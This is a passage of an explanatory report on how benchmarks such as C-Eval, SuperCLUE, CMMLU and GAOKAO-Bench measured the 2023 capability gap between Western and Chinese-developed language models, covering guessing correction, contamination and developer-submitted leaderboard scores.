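# The capability gap between leading Western and Chinese-developed language models in 2023, and how benchmarks measured it

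## The models of 2023 and the ways of comparing them

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next words. It can answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. In 2023 the strongest models came from American companies, above all OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dozens of Chinese companies, universities and institutes released competing models. The capability gap is the difference between the best Western and the best Chinese-developed model on a stated measure.

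How Chinese models ranked in 2023 depended a good deal on the measure. The South China Morning Post, which the Chinese technology company Alibaba owns, reported on two rankings from that year. Xinhua Institute, a think tank of China's state news agency, put ERNIE Bot, from the search company Baidu, first among the Chinese chatbots. CLUE, a Chinese group that tests language models, put the cybersecurity firm 360 first among Chinese developers and the voice-recognition firm iFlytek second. Both rankings placed these Chinese leaders below OpenAI's GPT-4 and its older GPT-3.5.

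### The models

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, initially using a GPT-3.5 model. The previous month, the US government had restricted exports of the most powerful chips for training such models. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recall in *Beyond DeepSeek* that Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China, whose government had launched a comprehensive AI plan five years before. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023 and became the frontier model, the most capable one available. Most testers compared other models against it that year.

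On the same day Zhipu AI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University, put its chatbot ChatGLM-130B online, named for its 130 billion parameters, the values set during training. Zhipu also released a free version with about 6 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card. It drew far more attention than its makers had expected, according to *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Two days later Baidu began invitation-only tests of ERNIE Bot. Alibaba Cloud announced Tongyi Qianwen in April (Alibaba Cloud, 2023), iFlytek launched SparkDesk in May (TechNode, 2023), and 360 launched 360 Zhinao 4.0 in June (Lv, 2023, *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0*). By late August the Internet Society of China had counted more than 80 Chinese language models (cited in Cheng, 2023, *Catching up, eyeing edge in chatbot niches*).

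The table lists the models that matter most for the comparisons of 2023. "Weights" means the developer published the model's parameters, so anyone could download and run it. An API is an interface that lets other programs send questions to a model on the developer's servers.

| Model | Developer | Release | Access in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | OpenAI | 30 November 2022 | Website, API |
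| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | Website, API |
| Claude | Anthropic | March 2023 | API, later a website |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | November 2023 | API |
| ChatGLM | Zhipu AI, Tsinghua University | 14 March 2023; new small versions on 25 June and 27 October | Website for the large model, weights for the small ones |
| ERNIE Bot (Wenxin Yiyan) | Baidu | 16 March 2023 | By invitation; open to all from 31 August |
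| Tongyi Qianwen (Qwen) | Alibaba Cloud | 11 April 2023 | Beta test for businesses; weights of a small version from August |
| MOSS | Fudan University | April 2023 | Weights |
| SparkDesk | iFlytek | 6 May 2023 | Limited at first; open to all from early September |
| MiniMax (abab) | MiniMax | In outside tests by May 2023 | API |
| 360 Brain (Zhinao) 4.0 | 360 | 13 June 2023 | Closed beta test, on application |
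| Baichuan | Baichuan AI | June 2023 (7 billion parameters), July (13 billion) | Weights |
| Yi | 01.AI | November 2023 | Weights |

One name often covers several quite different models. Zeng, Xu and colleagues report that the March version of the small ChatGLM model correctly answered 23.7% of the questions in C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, which is about what random guessing among four options would give. The June version reached 51.7% and the October version 69.0%, though the October score is for the base model, before its training as a chatbot, so the three scores are not perfectly comparable. A score from 2023 therefore needs a version and a date to be of much use in measuring the gap.

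### Who could test what

OpenAI did not officially offer GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 in mainland China. Early in 2023, Chinese authorities also blocked ChatGPT's website and told local technology firms not to offer access to the service, according to The Wire China, which cited Nikkei Asia. Most people in China therefore had no official way to compare GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot by asking both the same question. Researchers could get around this, and the Chinese teams behind two of the year's comparisons say they used GPT-4 through an API.

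The big Chinese chatbots were in some ways harder to access. China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April and spent much of the year reviewing products. It did not approve the first eight for public use until 30 August, according to KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* (2023). SparkDesk was not among them and opened to the public a week later, according to Li's *iFlytek Releases Large AI Model to Public following Baidu and Douyin* (2023). MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes the late start to the state's heavy regulatory requirements.

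Testers' access to Chinese models varied. *SuperCLUE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) ran a website where users voted on the answers of anonymous Chinese models, but had to leave out ERNIE Bot, SparkDesk and 360 Brain because it lacked access to them. It did test all three on its fixed questions, through APIs according to the paper. For a different test, *Evaluating the Generation Capabilities of Large Chinese Language Models* (Zeng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reached ERNIE Bot and SparkDesk only through their public web pages. Web access is weaker than API access because testers usually cannot fix the model's version or settings, and the site's filters may alter the answers.

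Limited access also affected which models appear in the results. Six of the nine Chinese-developed models that Zeng, Xue and colleagues tested were downloadable ones with 6 to 13 billion parameters. The average score of all nine would be a poor measure of how far Baidu's or iFlytek's models were behind OpenAI's.

### Eight tests in just over seven weeks

Chinese-language tests existed before ChatGPT. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China’s Large Language Model Landscape*, name CLUE (from the group of that name) and CUGE as the most widely used. But Xu and colleagues judged most older tests unsuitable for models that could reason through complex problems, and the newer exam collections, such as the American MMLU, were in English. According to SuperCLUE's founding announcement, reproduced in ByteNote's *中文AI能力评测发布,即中文通用大模型综合性基准*, its makers wanted to know how well Chinese models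 did on different tasks, how far they had come relative to the leading international models, and how they compared with people.

Several teams had the same idea at about the same time. Zeng, Xue and colleagues give these release dates for 2023:

- 25 April: MMCU, 11,846 multiple-choice questions from the college entrance exam and from medicine, law and psychology, with public answers.
- 9 May: SuperCLUE, whose makers at first published neither questions nor code.
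- 15 May: C-Eval, 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. The questions are public, but the makers keep the answers and score submissions themselves.
- 17 May: M3KE, 20,477 multiple-choice questions across 71 tasks, also without public answers.
- 21 May: GAOKAO-Bench, 2,811 questions from the college entrance exams of 2010 to 2022, of which 1,030 need written answers that experts mark.
- 9 June: Xiezhi, 249,587 multiple-choice questions, only a fraction of them public.
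- 10 June: FlagEval, which combines existing multiple-choice sets with some questions for free answers.
- 15 June: CMMLU, 11,528 multiple-choice questions in 67 subjects, with public answers.

Most of the questions in the eight benchmarks are multiple choice. Zeng, Xue and colleagues overstate this when they complain that all eight rely on multiple choice exclusively, since by their own description GAOKAO-Bench and FlagEval also include written answers.

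Some of those who measured the gap had a stake in the result. Developers wanted results they could use to improve and advertise their models. Buyers wanted them too. According to the market study that SenseTime's *AI 大模型市场研究报告（2023）* (2023) presents to customers, chief executives and finance chiefs, as well as technical staff, were now looking for uses for such models. Investors also ran tests, and ZhenFund's *How Fast is the Progress of Domestic Large-Scale Models?* (2023) reports one that the venture fund ran on ten models in May. In June, a research institute under China's industry ministry passed a model from the company 360 in its evaluation of "trustworthy" language models (TechNode, 2023). The institute's working group on such models had vice chairs from iFlytek, Huawei and Baidu.

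In Washington, the gap had become part of the argument about regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned the Senate in May 2023 that rules which slowed American industry might let China, or someone else, progress faster. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) replied in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, that such fears were overblown because Chinese language models trailed by years and relied heavily on American research and technology. Chinese researchers had told them the lag was at least two or three years. This estimate was informed opinion rather than a test result, and it seems to conflict with a paper Ding and Xiao had published in April, which found the best Chinese models "not far behind" the West. However, they were assessing models from 2020 to 2022, using parameter counts and scores on English-language tests. Toner, Xiao and Ding warn in *Foreign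 Affairs* that parameter counts can mislead.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that opponents of AI regulation still cite competition with China as an argument against it, although China has now largely caught up.

### How the tests keep score

A closed-ended question offers fixed options, and a program can mark it against an answer key. For example, SuperCLUE asks which of four writers is the source of a well-known Chinese saying about a drunkard whose mind is not on the wine (the answer is Ouyang Xiu). An open-ended question requires a free-text answer. One in SuperCLUE asks how to throw a ball as hard as possible and have it come back without touching or being attached to anything.

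Closed-ended questions are usually scored by accuracy, the percentage of correct answers. For example, 210 right out of 300 is 70%. Differences between scores are given in percentage points, so 70% is 10 points above 60%. On questions with four options, a model that guesses will average 25%, so scores are informative only above that level.

Free-text answers have to be judged, either by a person or by another language model, called a model judge. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a question with two answers, one from the tested model and one from ChatGPT, and asked it to pick the better one or declare a tie. On the ball riddle, GPT-4 picked an answer about putting spin on the ball over one that mentioned gravity, although the usual solution is to throw the ball straight up and let gravity bring it back. One odd verdict is weak evidence about thousands of others, but it shows the kind of error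 a model judge can make.

Zeng, Xue and colleagues used a formula, rather than a judge, to compare each free-form answer with a reference answer. For non-mathematical questions, 70% of the score depends on shared wording and 30% on a computed similarity of meaning, so a correct answer loses marks if its wording differs from the reference.

A win-and-tie rate is the share of paired comparisons in which a model's answer is judged better than its opponent's or equally good. If two models each win 40 comparisons and tie 20, both have a rate of 60%, so a rate above 50% does not by itself mean that a model usually wins. The rate also depends on the opponent. A model that ties or beats ChatGPT half the time may tie or beat a weaker model far more often.

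Elo ratings, which come from chess, are meant to deal with that. Each model has a rating that rises when it wins and falls when it loses, and an unexpected result moves it further. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A, with a tie as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

A lead of 100 points thus predicts that A will win about 64% of the contests, and a lead of 200 points about 76%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among models in the same pool, so a rating of 1,000 on one platform cannot be compared with a rating of 1,000 on another.

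Any of these scores can be distorted by contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data. A model trained on a web page containing the MMCU questions and answers may score well on MMCU from memory. Keeping the questions secret lowers that risk but also keeps outsiders from checking the test. The eight tests above differ considerably in how they balance the two.

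### Points and months

People in the industry mostly described the gap in units of time. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in late March 2023 that ERNIE Bot was "two months behind" ChatGPT, and later explained that closing those two months could take anything from a short while to "forever". Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, had put ChatGPT two years ahead of Chinese models. He withdrew the estimate when he launched his own model, Li Biao reported for the news site Jiemian. In the lecture slides *ChatGLM*, the Tsinghua researcher Dong (2023) takes GPT-4 as a sign that Chinese research was still a generation behind. None of these remarks included a method for calculating the gap.

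A lag in months can be defined exactly as the time between a frontier model's reaching some score and a Chinese-developed model's matching it. This lag and the gap in points can move in opposite directions. Suppose the best Western model scores 50 in one January and 55 the next, when the best Chinese model reaches 50. The gap is 5 points and the lag is 12 months. Over the following year the Western score climbs steadily to 80 and the Chinese one to 70. The gap has doubled to 10 points, but the lag has more than halved, because the Western model passed 70 only about five months ago. The gap can also shrink while the lag grows. Once the leading models get nearly everything right on a test, their scores can barely rise, so the gap shrinks as the other models improve, however slowly they do so.

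Measuring a gap in points takes only two models' scores on one test, whereas measuring a lag takes dated scores over a period, and the lag has no final value until a trailing model matches the leader's score. For example, on a test where no Chinese-developed model had matched GPT-4 by the end of June 2023, the lag was known only to be at least three and a half months, the time since GPT-4's release.

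## Multiple-choice exams in Chinese

GPT-4 led on C-Eval, SuperCLUE and GAOKAO-Bench, three tests from spring 2023, but the size of its lead depended on the subjects, how testers posed the questions, and which Chinese-developed models they could test.

### C-Eval

C-Eval's subjects span four levels of difficulty: middle school, high school, college, and professional exams such as those for doctors, lawyers and civil servants. Huang, Bai and colleagues (2023) argue in *C-EVAL* that translating an English-language test would not be enough, because models for users in China should know Chinese culture, history and law.

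Questions from China's national exams are widely available online, so the team took most of its questions from mock exams and small local exams to lower the risk of contamination. These were usually in PDF or Word files rather than plain web text. Some college questions were past exam questions that students at leading universities had posted, and the website Weipu authorized the use of about 2,000 that were not freely available. Contamination is still possible because most of the mock exams were online too. Every question has four options. Where the original had more, the team deleted wrong ones at random.

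Testers can ask the model to answer such a question with only a letter (answer-only) or to write out its reasoning step by step before choosing (chain-of-thought). They can also first show it five solved questions from the same subject (five-shot) or none (zero-shot). The table gives the accuracy of seven of the models; random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Zero-shot, answer only | Five-shot, answer only | Five-shot, chain of thought | C-Eval Hard, five-shot, answer only |
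|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.4 | 68.7 | 68.3 | 54.9 |
| ChatGPT | 51.0 | 54.4 | 50.0 | 41.4 |
| Claude 1.3 | 50.5 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| MiniMax | – | 49.0 | – | 27.3 |
| GLM-130B | 44.0 | 40.3 | 28.8 | 30.3 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 38.9 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 23.1 |
| MOSS | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 24.0 |

GPT-4 was the only model to average more than 60%. In the five-shot test, ChatGPT and Claude scored about 14 points lower, and MiniMax, the best Chinese-developed model, scored another 5 points below them. The test has more than 12,000 questions, so chance shifts these averages by less than a point either way. The ranking of the top four is therefore fairly reliable, except that ChatGPT and Claude are nearly tied.

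The paper's two versions give different headline scores for GPT-4. The score is 68.7% in the preprint of May 2023 and 66.4% in the version that Huang, Bai and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The preprint reported only five-shot results. The lower score comes from a zero-shot test added in the conference version, and it appears in that version's introduction. Both versions report the same five-shot score of 68.7%.

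The choice of setting has little effect on GPT-4's score but a large effect on its lead over GLM-130B, a Tsinghua model without special training for conversation. GLM-130B did worse with solved examples and much worse when it had to reason in writing, so GPT-4's lead grew from 22.4 points zero-shot to 28.4 five-shot and 39.5 with chain of thought. Huang and colleagues suspect that such models were not trained on solved examples or written reasoning of this kind. If so, part of the larger gap reflects unfamiliarity with the format rather than weaker knowledge of the subject. In the preprint the team had preferred the five-shot test because it shows what a developer could get out of a model with a little more training. Zero-shot is closer to what ordinary users do and is probably the fairer basis for comparing chatbots.

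The conference version also leaves out MiniMax, so GLM-130B is its best Chinese-developed model. As a result, the five-shot gap between GPT-4 and the best Chinese-developed model is 19.7 points in the preprint and 28.4 in the conference paper, although no score has changed.

MiniMax may not have been the best model from a Chinese company, since the C-Eval team did not have permission to test ERNIE Bot, Tongyi Qianwen or SparkDesk and publish the results. C-Eval's leaderboard later included scores for many other models, but it mixes the team's own tests with results that users submitted.

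### Knowledge and reasoning

MiniMax scored higher than ChatGPT in the humanities (56.6% to 50.9%) but lower in STEM subjects (40.6% to 52.9%). It trailed GPT-4 by 8 points in the humanities and by more than 26 in STEM.

MiniMax matched GPT-4 in a few subjects specific to China. Both models got 77.3% in "ideological and moral cultivation", a compulsory college course, and MiniMax led by less than half a point, or about one question, in both art studies and modern Chinese history. With some two hundred questions per subject, chance can easily move a score by 6 points, so these results show only rough equality. But in discrete mathematics, GPT-4 got 66.7% and MiniMax got 23.5%, about what guessing would give.

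Huang and colleagues put eight difficult science subjects into a separate test, C-Eval Hard: advanced mathematics, discrete mathematics, probability and statistics, college physics and chemistry, and high-school mathematics, physics and chemistry. A student can memorize the answer to an ordinary C-Eval economics question about what a more strongly curved Lorenz curve implies about inequality. But one C-Eval Hard question requires working out an integral over the surface of a region between a plane and the three coordinate planes. GPT-4 fell to 54.9% on this test, and MiniMax to 27.3%, barely above chance. Only the models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored at least 10 points above chance.

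In May 2023, two American companies led nearly all other developers on C-Eval, Western as well as Chinese. LLaMA-65B, from the American company Meta, scored 31.7% on C-Eval Hard, about the same as GLM-130B, and scored below both GLM-130B and MiniMax on the full test. However, LLaMA's developers had trained it mostly on English text, which put it at a disadvantage on a Chinese exam.

Reasoning did not remain a typical weakness of Chinese-developed models. In 2025, 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong tested text-only reasoning in Chinese. Their paper, *大语言模型推理能力榜*, ranked Doubao 1.5 Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, first overall, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.

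MiniMax's API censored its output, withdrawing anything it classed as potentially sensitive, including the names of politicians and passages about wars. Single-letter answers rarely trigger such a filter, but explanations of reasoning about modern history do. The team could therefore publish MiniMax's chain-of-thought results only for the sciences.

### Correcting for guessing

A score of 27.3% looks like half of GPT-4's 54.9%, but a model that knew nothing would get 25%. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and picks at random among the four options for the rest. Its expected score *s* is then

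s = k + (1 − k) / 4,

and solving for *k* gives

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75.

Applied to the five-shot scores of GPT-4 and MiniMax, the formula gives these percentages:

| Test | GPT-4 | MiniMax | Gap in points | MiniMax's score as a share of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval, as published | 68.7 | 49.0 | 19.7 | 71% |
| C-Eval, corrected | 58.3 | 32.0 | 26.3 | 55% |
| C-Eval Hard, as published | 54.9 | 27.3 | 27.6 | 50% |
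| C-Eval Hard, corrected | 39.9 | 3.1 | 36.8 | 8% |

Correcting for guessing on a four-option exam means subtracting 25 points from each score and dividing the result by 0.75. The 25 points cancel out when two scores are compared, so every gap grows by exactly a third and the ranking stays the same. Ratios between scores change much more, especially near the bottom of the scale, so saying that one model reaches "half" or "70%" of another's score means little unless both scores are corrected.

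The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. A model that can always rule out two of the four options and guesses between the other two will score 50%, which the formula corrects to 33%, although the model knows none of the answers for certain. The formula can also underestimate what a model knows. ChatGLM-6B scored 3.5% in advanced mathematics in the five-shot test, which corrects to minus 29%, whereas random guessing would score about 25% before correction. The model probably often failed to return a usable letter, especially since its score rose to 23.1% with chain of thought. Multiple-choice scores therefore partly measure whether a model can answer in the required format.

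### The first round of SuperCLUE

SuperCLUE's makers are university researchers, many from Westlake University, according to ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models*. They had access to SparkDesk. Two days after the release, CLUE (2023) added Claude and ChatGLM-130B, bringing the total to ten models.

All questions in this round were multiple choice. They fall into three groups:

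- Basic abilities, ten in all, such as understanding meaning, dialogue, logic, calculation, code and playing a role.
- Ten abilities specific to Chinese, among them idioms, classical poetry, dialects and the shapes of characters.
- Professional knowledge in more than 50 fields, from high-school physics to clinical medicine and accounting.

In one logic question, Xiao Ming's wife has had twins, and the model must choose what follows about the family. The right answer is that nobody can tell how many children the family has or what sex they are. A program extracted the chosen letter from each reply and marked the answer wrong if it found none. Several people then checked the results by hand, and their findings basically matched the program's.

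SparkDesk, the best Chinese-developed model, had a total score 23 points below GPT-4's and 13 below that of GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind the free ChatGPT. Since every question had four options, correcting for guessing widens the 23-point gap to about 31. SparkDesk also scored 20 points more than Vicuna-13B, a small American model that had done well in English. CLUE took this as a sign that Chinese users needed models trained for Chinese, but the evidence is weak because SparkDesk and Vicuna differed in many ways besides language. BELLE-13B, which its developers had built on Meta's LLaMA and trained further on Chinese text, is a better comparison. It beat Vicuna by more than 10 points.

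On logic and calculation, most models other than GPT-4 scored between 30 and 50, or about 7 to 33 after correction for guessing, which agrees with C-Eval Hard. The Chinese-developed models generally got 60 to 70% on the basic abilities but only 30 to 60% on the Chinese-specific and professional questions. CLUE was comparing the models' scores across groups of questions, and a model can score poorly on a group, such as classical couplets, and still match its rivals there. The results are therefore compatible with C-Eval, where MiniMax was strong in Chinese subjects relative to ChatGPT and GPT-4.

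To provide a human baseline, three assessors answered the basic and Chinese-specific questions, and their majority answer was scored. The baseline was 98% on the basic abilities and 95% on the Chinese-specific ones, and it was 30 points above GPT-4 in calculation. Professional knowledge had no human baseline, and ordinary people would presumably have done much worse there. Majority voting also raises the human score. If three people each get 90% right and err independently, their majority will be right about 97% of the time. The baseline shows that the questions had clear answers, but not how well a typical person would score.

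CLUE itself listed the round's main weaknesses. The test had rather few questions on the basic and Chinese-specific abilities, and it may have missed some abilities altogether. Its multiple-choice format was not well suited to subjective and open questions. Many Chinese-developed models were missing, some because CLUE could not get a version to test, and the ten that took part differed greatly in size. The small number of questions makes the scores for single abilities unreliable. The differences in size matter less here because the capability gap is between the best models on each side, whatever their size.

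The limits of the format are clearest in the category that CLUE called "generation and creation". GPT-4 led the other models there by at least 20 points, but the task was to pick the best of four texts, not to write one. The two skills may be correlated, but the scores don't measure how closely. By July, SuperCLUE had free-text questions as well as closed-ended ones.

### CMMLU and GAOKAO-Bench

CMMLU is a Chinese counterpart to MMLU that partly overlaps with C-Eval. Besides the usual exam subjects, it covers everyday matters such as Chinese food culture and driving rules. *CMMLU* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 18 multilingual and Chinese-oriented models. Most had trouble reaching 50%, even with solved examples and chain-of-thought prompts. After correction for guessing, a score of 50% falls to one third. This result supports C-Eval's findings on the general level of models in 2023,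 but it doesn't measure the gap between the best ones. In 2026 the test is nearly saturated, with a top score of 91.6% on LLM Reference's *CMMLU* page, achieved by a model from the Chinese company Tencent.

GAOKAO-Bench, named after the college entrance exam, includes ERNIE Bot and written answers, which C-Eval and CMMLU lack. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the models multiple-choice and written questions without solved examples. The written answers range from single missing words to worked solutions in mathematics and responses about literary texts. Two teachers marked each written answer, and its score was the average of their marks. The teachers worked at Caoyang No. 2 High School in Shanghai, according to the project's GitHub page, *GAOKAO-Bench*.

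To make the scores comparable to a student's, the researchers weighted each part as the real exam does. Students take either the sciences or the humanities, each with a maximum of 750 points. The March version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 447 in the sciences and 485 in the humanities. Baidu's ERNIE Bot, in a version labelled 15 June, scored 333 and 397, and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5-turbo scored 300 and 368. ERNIE Bot was ahead of GPT-3.5-turbo but behind GPT-4 by 114 points in the sciences and 88 in the humanities.

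Most of this gap comes from one subject. The table combines the published scores and weights into points per subject.

| Subject | Maximum | GPT-4 | ERNIE Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 150 | 78 | 81 |
| English | 150 | 137 | 53 |
| Mathematics (sciences) | 150 | 54 | 38 |
| Mathematics (humanities) | 150 | 63 | 53 |
| Physics | 110 | 62 | 38 |
| Chemistry | 100 | 40 | 48 |
| Biology | 90 | 76 | 75 |
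| Politics | 100 | 63 | 70 |
| History | 100 | 69 | 70 |
| Geography | 100 | 74 | 71 |

English accounts for about 85 points of GPT-4's lead. Without it, GPT-4 would be ahead by about 29 points out of 600 in the sciences, because of physics and mathematics, and by fewer than 5 in the humanities. English might matter little when comparing chatbots for Chinese students, and C-Eval leaves it out as a school subject, but it matters a good deal when comparing general capability, because much of the world's scientific writing and program documentation is in English.

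The gap was also smaller on written questions, where ERNIE Bot trailed GPT-4 by 3.5 points (48.4% against 51.9%), than on multiple-choice questions, where it trailed by 15.6 (56.6% against 72.2%). This is weak evidence that ERNIE Bot wrote nearly as well as GPT-4. English, the subject in which ERNIE Bot did worst, has little effect on the written average because it supplies only 49 of the 1,030 written questions, compared with 285 of the 1,781 multiple-choice ones. Both models also scored low on the written part of mathematics for science students (24.1% for GPT-4 and 17.0% for ERNIE Bot), which limited how far apart they could be in that subject.

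The gap also depends on who marks the written answers. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo mark the same answers in place of the teachers, GPT-4's lead over ERNIE Bot fell from 114 to 92 points in the sciences and rose from 88 to 99 in the humanities.

Since the questions come from past exams, contamination is a serious possibility. To check for it, Zhang and colleagues gave six models the multiple-choice questions from the 2023 exam. All six did worse than on the older questions, the two GPT-4 versions by 0.6 and 2.4 points and four small Chinese-developed models by 2.6 to 6.7. The researchers attribute the drop to normal variation in difficulty. They may be right, but contamination would also produce a drop across all six models. The check did not include ERNIE Bot.

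### What exam scores capture

Exams measure recall and subject knowledge well. They cover dozens of fields at low cost, and anyone with access to the same model version and settings should get nearly the same score. Exam results from 2023 consistently show that Chinese-developed models were close to GPT-4, and sometimes level with it, in subjects that depend most on Chinese facts and texts, but well behind it in mathematics and physics.

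Huang and colleagues defend multiple choice as a simple but good proxy for advanced abilities, which developers could then bring out with further training. They also list things C-Eval does not test, including the use of outside software, safety, bias and robustness. Multiple-choice questions also do not show whether a model can hold a conversation, follow a user's instructions over several turns or write a report worth reading, which were the main uses of a chatbot in 2023.

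Exam results may also be less informative about a model than about a student. A student who solves the hard problems in an exam can usually solve the easy ones, so the total score helps predict how the student would do on other problems. *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024) tested whether this holds for models. It used complete gaokao exams, including questions with pictures, tested only models released before that year's exam, and had experienced gaokao examiners mark the written answers. It found that a question's difficulty predicts human results better than model results, so a model with a high total may still fail on simple questions.

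Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models on Discipline Knowledge Acquisition* that by 2024 some Chinese-developed models had become very competitive with GPT-4 on tests of subject knowledge. Earlier research had raised the suspicion that contamination was behind this progress, so they examined how much the models had memorized and how robust their knowledge was.

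## Developers' own scores and leaked test questions

GPT-4 led Chinese-developed models on C-Eval by almost 20 points when the C-Eval team released its first results on 15 May 2023. By 25 June, the leaderboard showed GPT-4 at 68.7%, behind ChatGLM2, a new version of the chatbot from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, at 71.1%.

### The C-Eval leaderboard

The table gives some of the leaderboard's entries as of late July 2023.

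| Model | Developer | Date | Source of the score | All subjects | C-Eval Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2 | Zhipu AI, Tsinghua | 25 June | Submission | 71.1 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 15 May | C-Eval team | 68.7 | 54.9 |
| SenseChat | SenseTime | 20 June | Submission | 66.1 | 45.1 |
| AiLMe-100B | APUS | 19 July | Submission | 65.2 | 55.3 |
| InternLM | SenseTime, Shanghai AI Laboratory | 1 June | Submission | 62.7 | 46.0 |
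| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 15 May | C-Eval team | 54.4 | 41.4 |
| Claude 1.3 | Anthropic | 15 May | C-Eval team | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Baichuan-13B | Baichuan AI | 9 July | Submission | 53.6 | 36.7 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | Zhipu AI, Tsinghua | 24 June | Submission | 51.7 | 37.1 |

C-Eval marked the results of its own runs with an asterisk, which is easy to miss and is lost when someone quotes only the ranking. For the other results, developers ran their models themselves and uploaded a file with one letter per question. The website compared the letters with the secret answers and returned the accuracy. The organizers never saw these models run, so they could not check which prompts the developers had used, or even whether the models had chosen the letters.

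Picking the best of several honest runs avoided the risk of faking answers for a company about to let the public try its model. C-Eval allows five submissions a day and puts a result on the public leaderboard only if the user asks. If changing the prompt shifts a model's score with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten attempts will be about 1.5 points above the average attempt, which is more than half of ChatGLM2's lead over GPT-4. The C-Eval team did something similar on a smaller scale by listing the better result for each model it tested both zero-shot and five-shot.

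The rise from MiniMax's 49.0% to ChatGLM2's 71.1% overstates how much any one model improved in those six weeks, because the May results did not include Zhipu's large chatbot or the models from Baidu, Alibaba and iFlytek.

ChatGLM2 led GPT-4 by 9.2 points in the humanities and 4.0 in the social sciences but trailed it by 2.7 in STEM subjects and 4.9 on C-Eval Hard. AiLMe-100B, from the Chinese company APUS, was the only submission in the table to match GPT-4 on C-Eval Hard. Its score there was 10 points below its overall average, compared with drops of 21 points for ChatGLM2 and 14 for GPT-4. That pattern is unusual, but the organizers had only the submitted answer letters to judge it by.

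The small models' scores are harder to explain. Huang and colleagues had criticized claims that models with around 10 billion parameters could match ChatGPT. They argued that such models might do well on simple tasks but lagged far behind on complex ones, and those they tested scored below 40% on C-Eval. A few weeks later, ChatGLM2-6B, with about 6 billion parameters, scored 51.7%, slightly above ChatGPT's zero-shot score of 51.0%. Either small models had improved very quickly or C-Eval had become a worse measure of the abilities it was meant to test. The scores alone don't show which. Huang and colleagues had designed C-Eval to help developers find their models' weaknesses, and they called it "far from perfect" for evaluating language models.

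### Baidu's claims

In late June, Baidu announced that ERNIE 3.5, the new model behind ERNIE Bot, had surpassed ChatGPT in overall ability and GPT-4 in several Chinese-language abilities. The South China Morning Post reported that Baidu cited a test by the state-run newspaper China Science Daily as evidence. According to NDTV, the newspaper used question sets including C-Eval and AGIEval. AGIEval contains actual questions from China's college entrance, lawyers' and civil service exams. Huang and colleagues had avoided questions of this kind for fear of contamination.

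An outside test largely supports the June claim, which was narrower than it may sound. On GAOKAO-Bench, a mid-June version of ERNIE Bot beat GPT-3.5-turbo overall and beat GPT-4 in Chinese and three other subjects, but it scored far below GPT-4 in total. However, GAOKAO-Bench also consists of past exam questions, so the same contamination could have affected both tests.

At the launch of ERNIE 4.0 in October, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that "Ernie is not inferior in any respect to GPT-4" (Fortune, 2023). Li then asked the chatbot about buying property, gave it mathematics problems and had it write a martial-arts novel. The live demonstration was an improvement on the scripted video Baidu had used to introduce ERNIE Bot in March, but the company still chose the tasks, and a few tasks could not show that ERNIE matched GPT-4 in every respect.

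### Practicing for exams

A model can rise on an exam leaderboard because it has become more capable in general, because its developer trained it on large numbers of exam questions, or because the test questions themselves were in its training data. Training on exam questions other than the test's own is legitimate, but it may raise exam scores more than other abilities.

Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Skywork*, measured how much exam practice can raise a model's benchmark scores. They worked for the Chinese company Kunlun and used an early version of their own model, Skywork-13B, which had trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text. It scored 28.3% on C-Eval, little better than guessing. They then trained it on another billion tokens of exercises with solutions, including national exam questions, textbook exercises and coding problems. Its C-Eval score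 rose to 50.8%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems in English, rose from 6.9% to 40.7%.

The extra text was only 0.2% of what the model had already been trained on, yet its C-Eval score rose by about as much as the difference between MiniMax's score in May and ChatGLM2's in June. The two gains are not equivalent, because a model that starts near 25% can improve a lot just by learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, while going from 50% to 70% is probably harder. But the experiment shows that a developer could gain many points on C-Eval quickly and cheaply.

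The practice made the model worse at predicting ordinary web pages in both English and Chinese. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) describes a similar trade-off in earlier research, where training a model on a benchmark's data raised its score on that benchmark but lowered its scores on unrelated tasks.

Wei and colleagues accept training on exam exercises, which they regard as a form of human knowledge that a model may as well absorb. They trained the final Skywork-13B on exercises too. About a fifth of the 130 billion tokens in its last training stage came from the exercise collection, and the finished model scored 60.6% on C-Eval. But they argue that comparisons become unfair when only some models have trained on exercises, and that users may overestimate those models.

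### Looking for leaked questions

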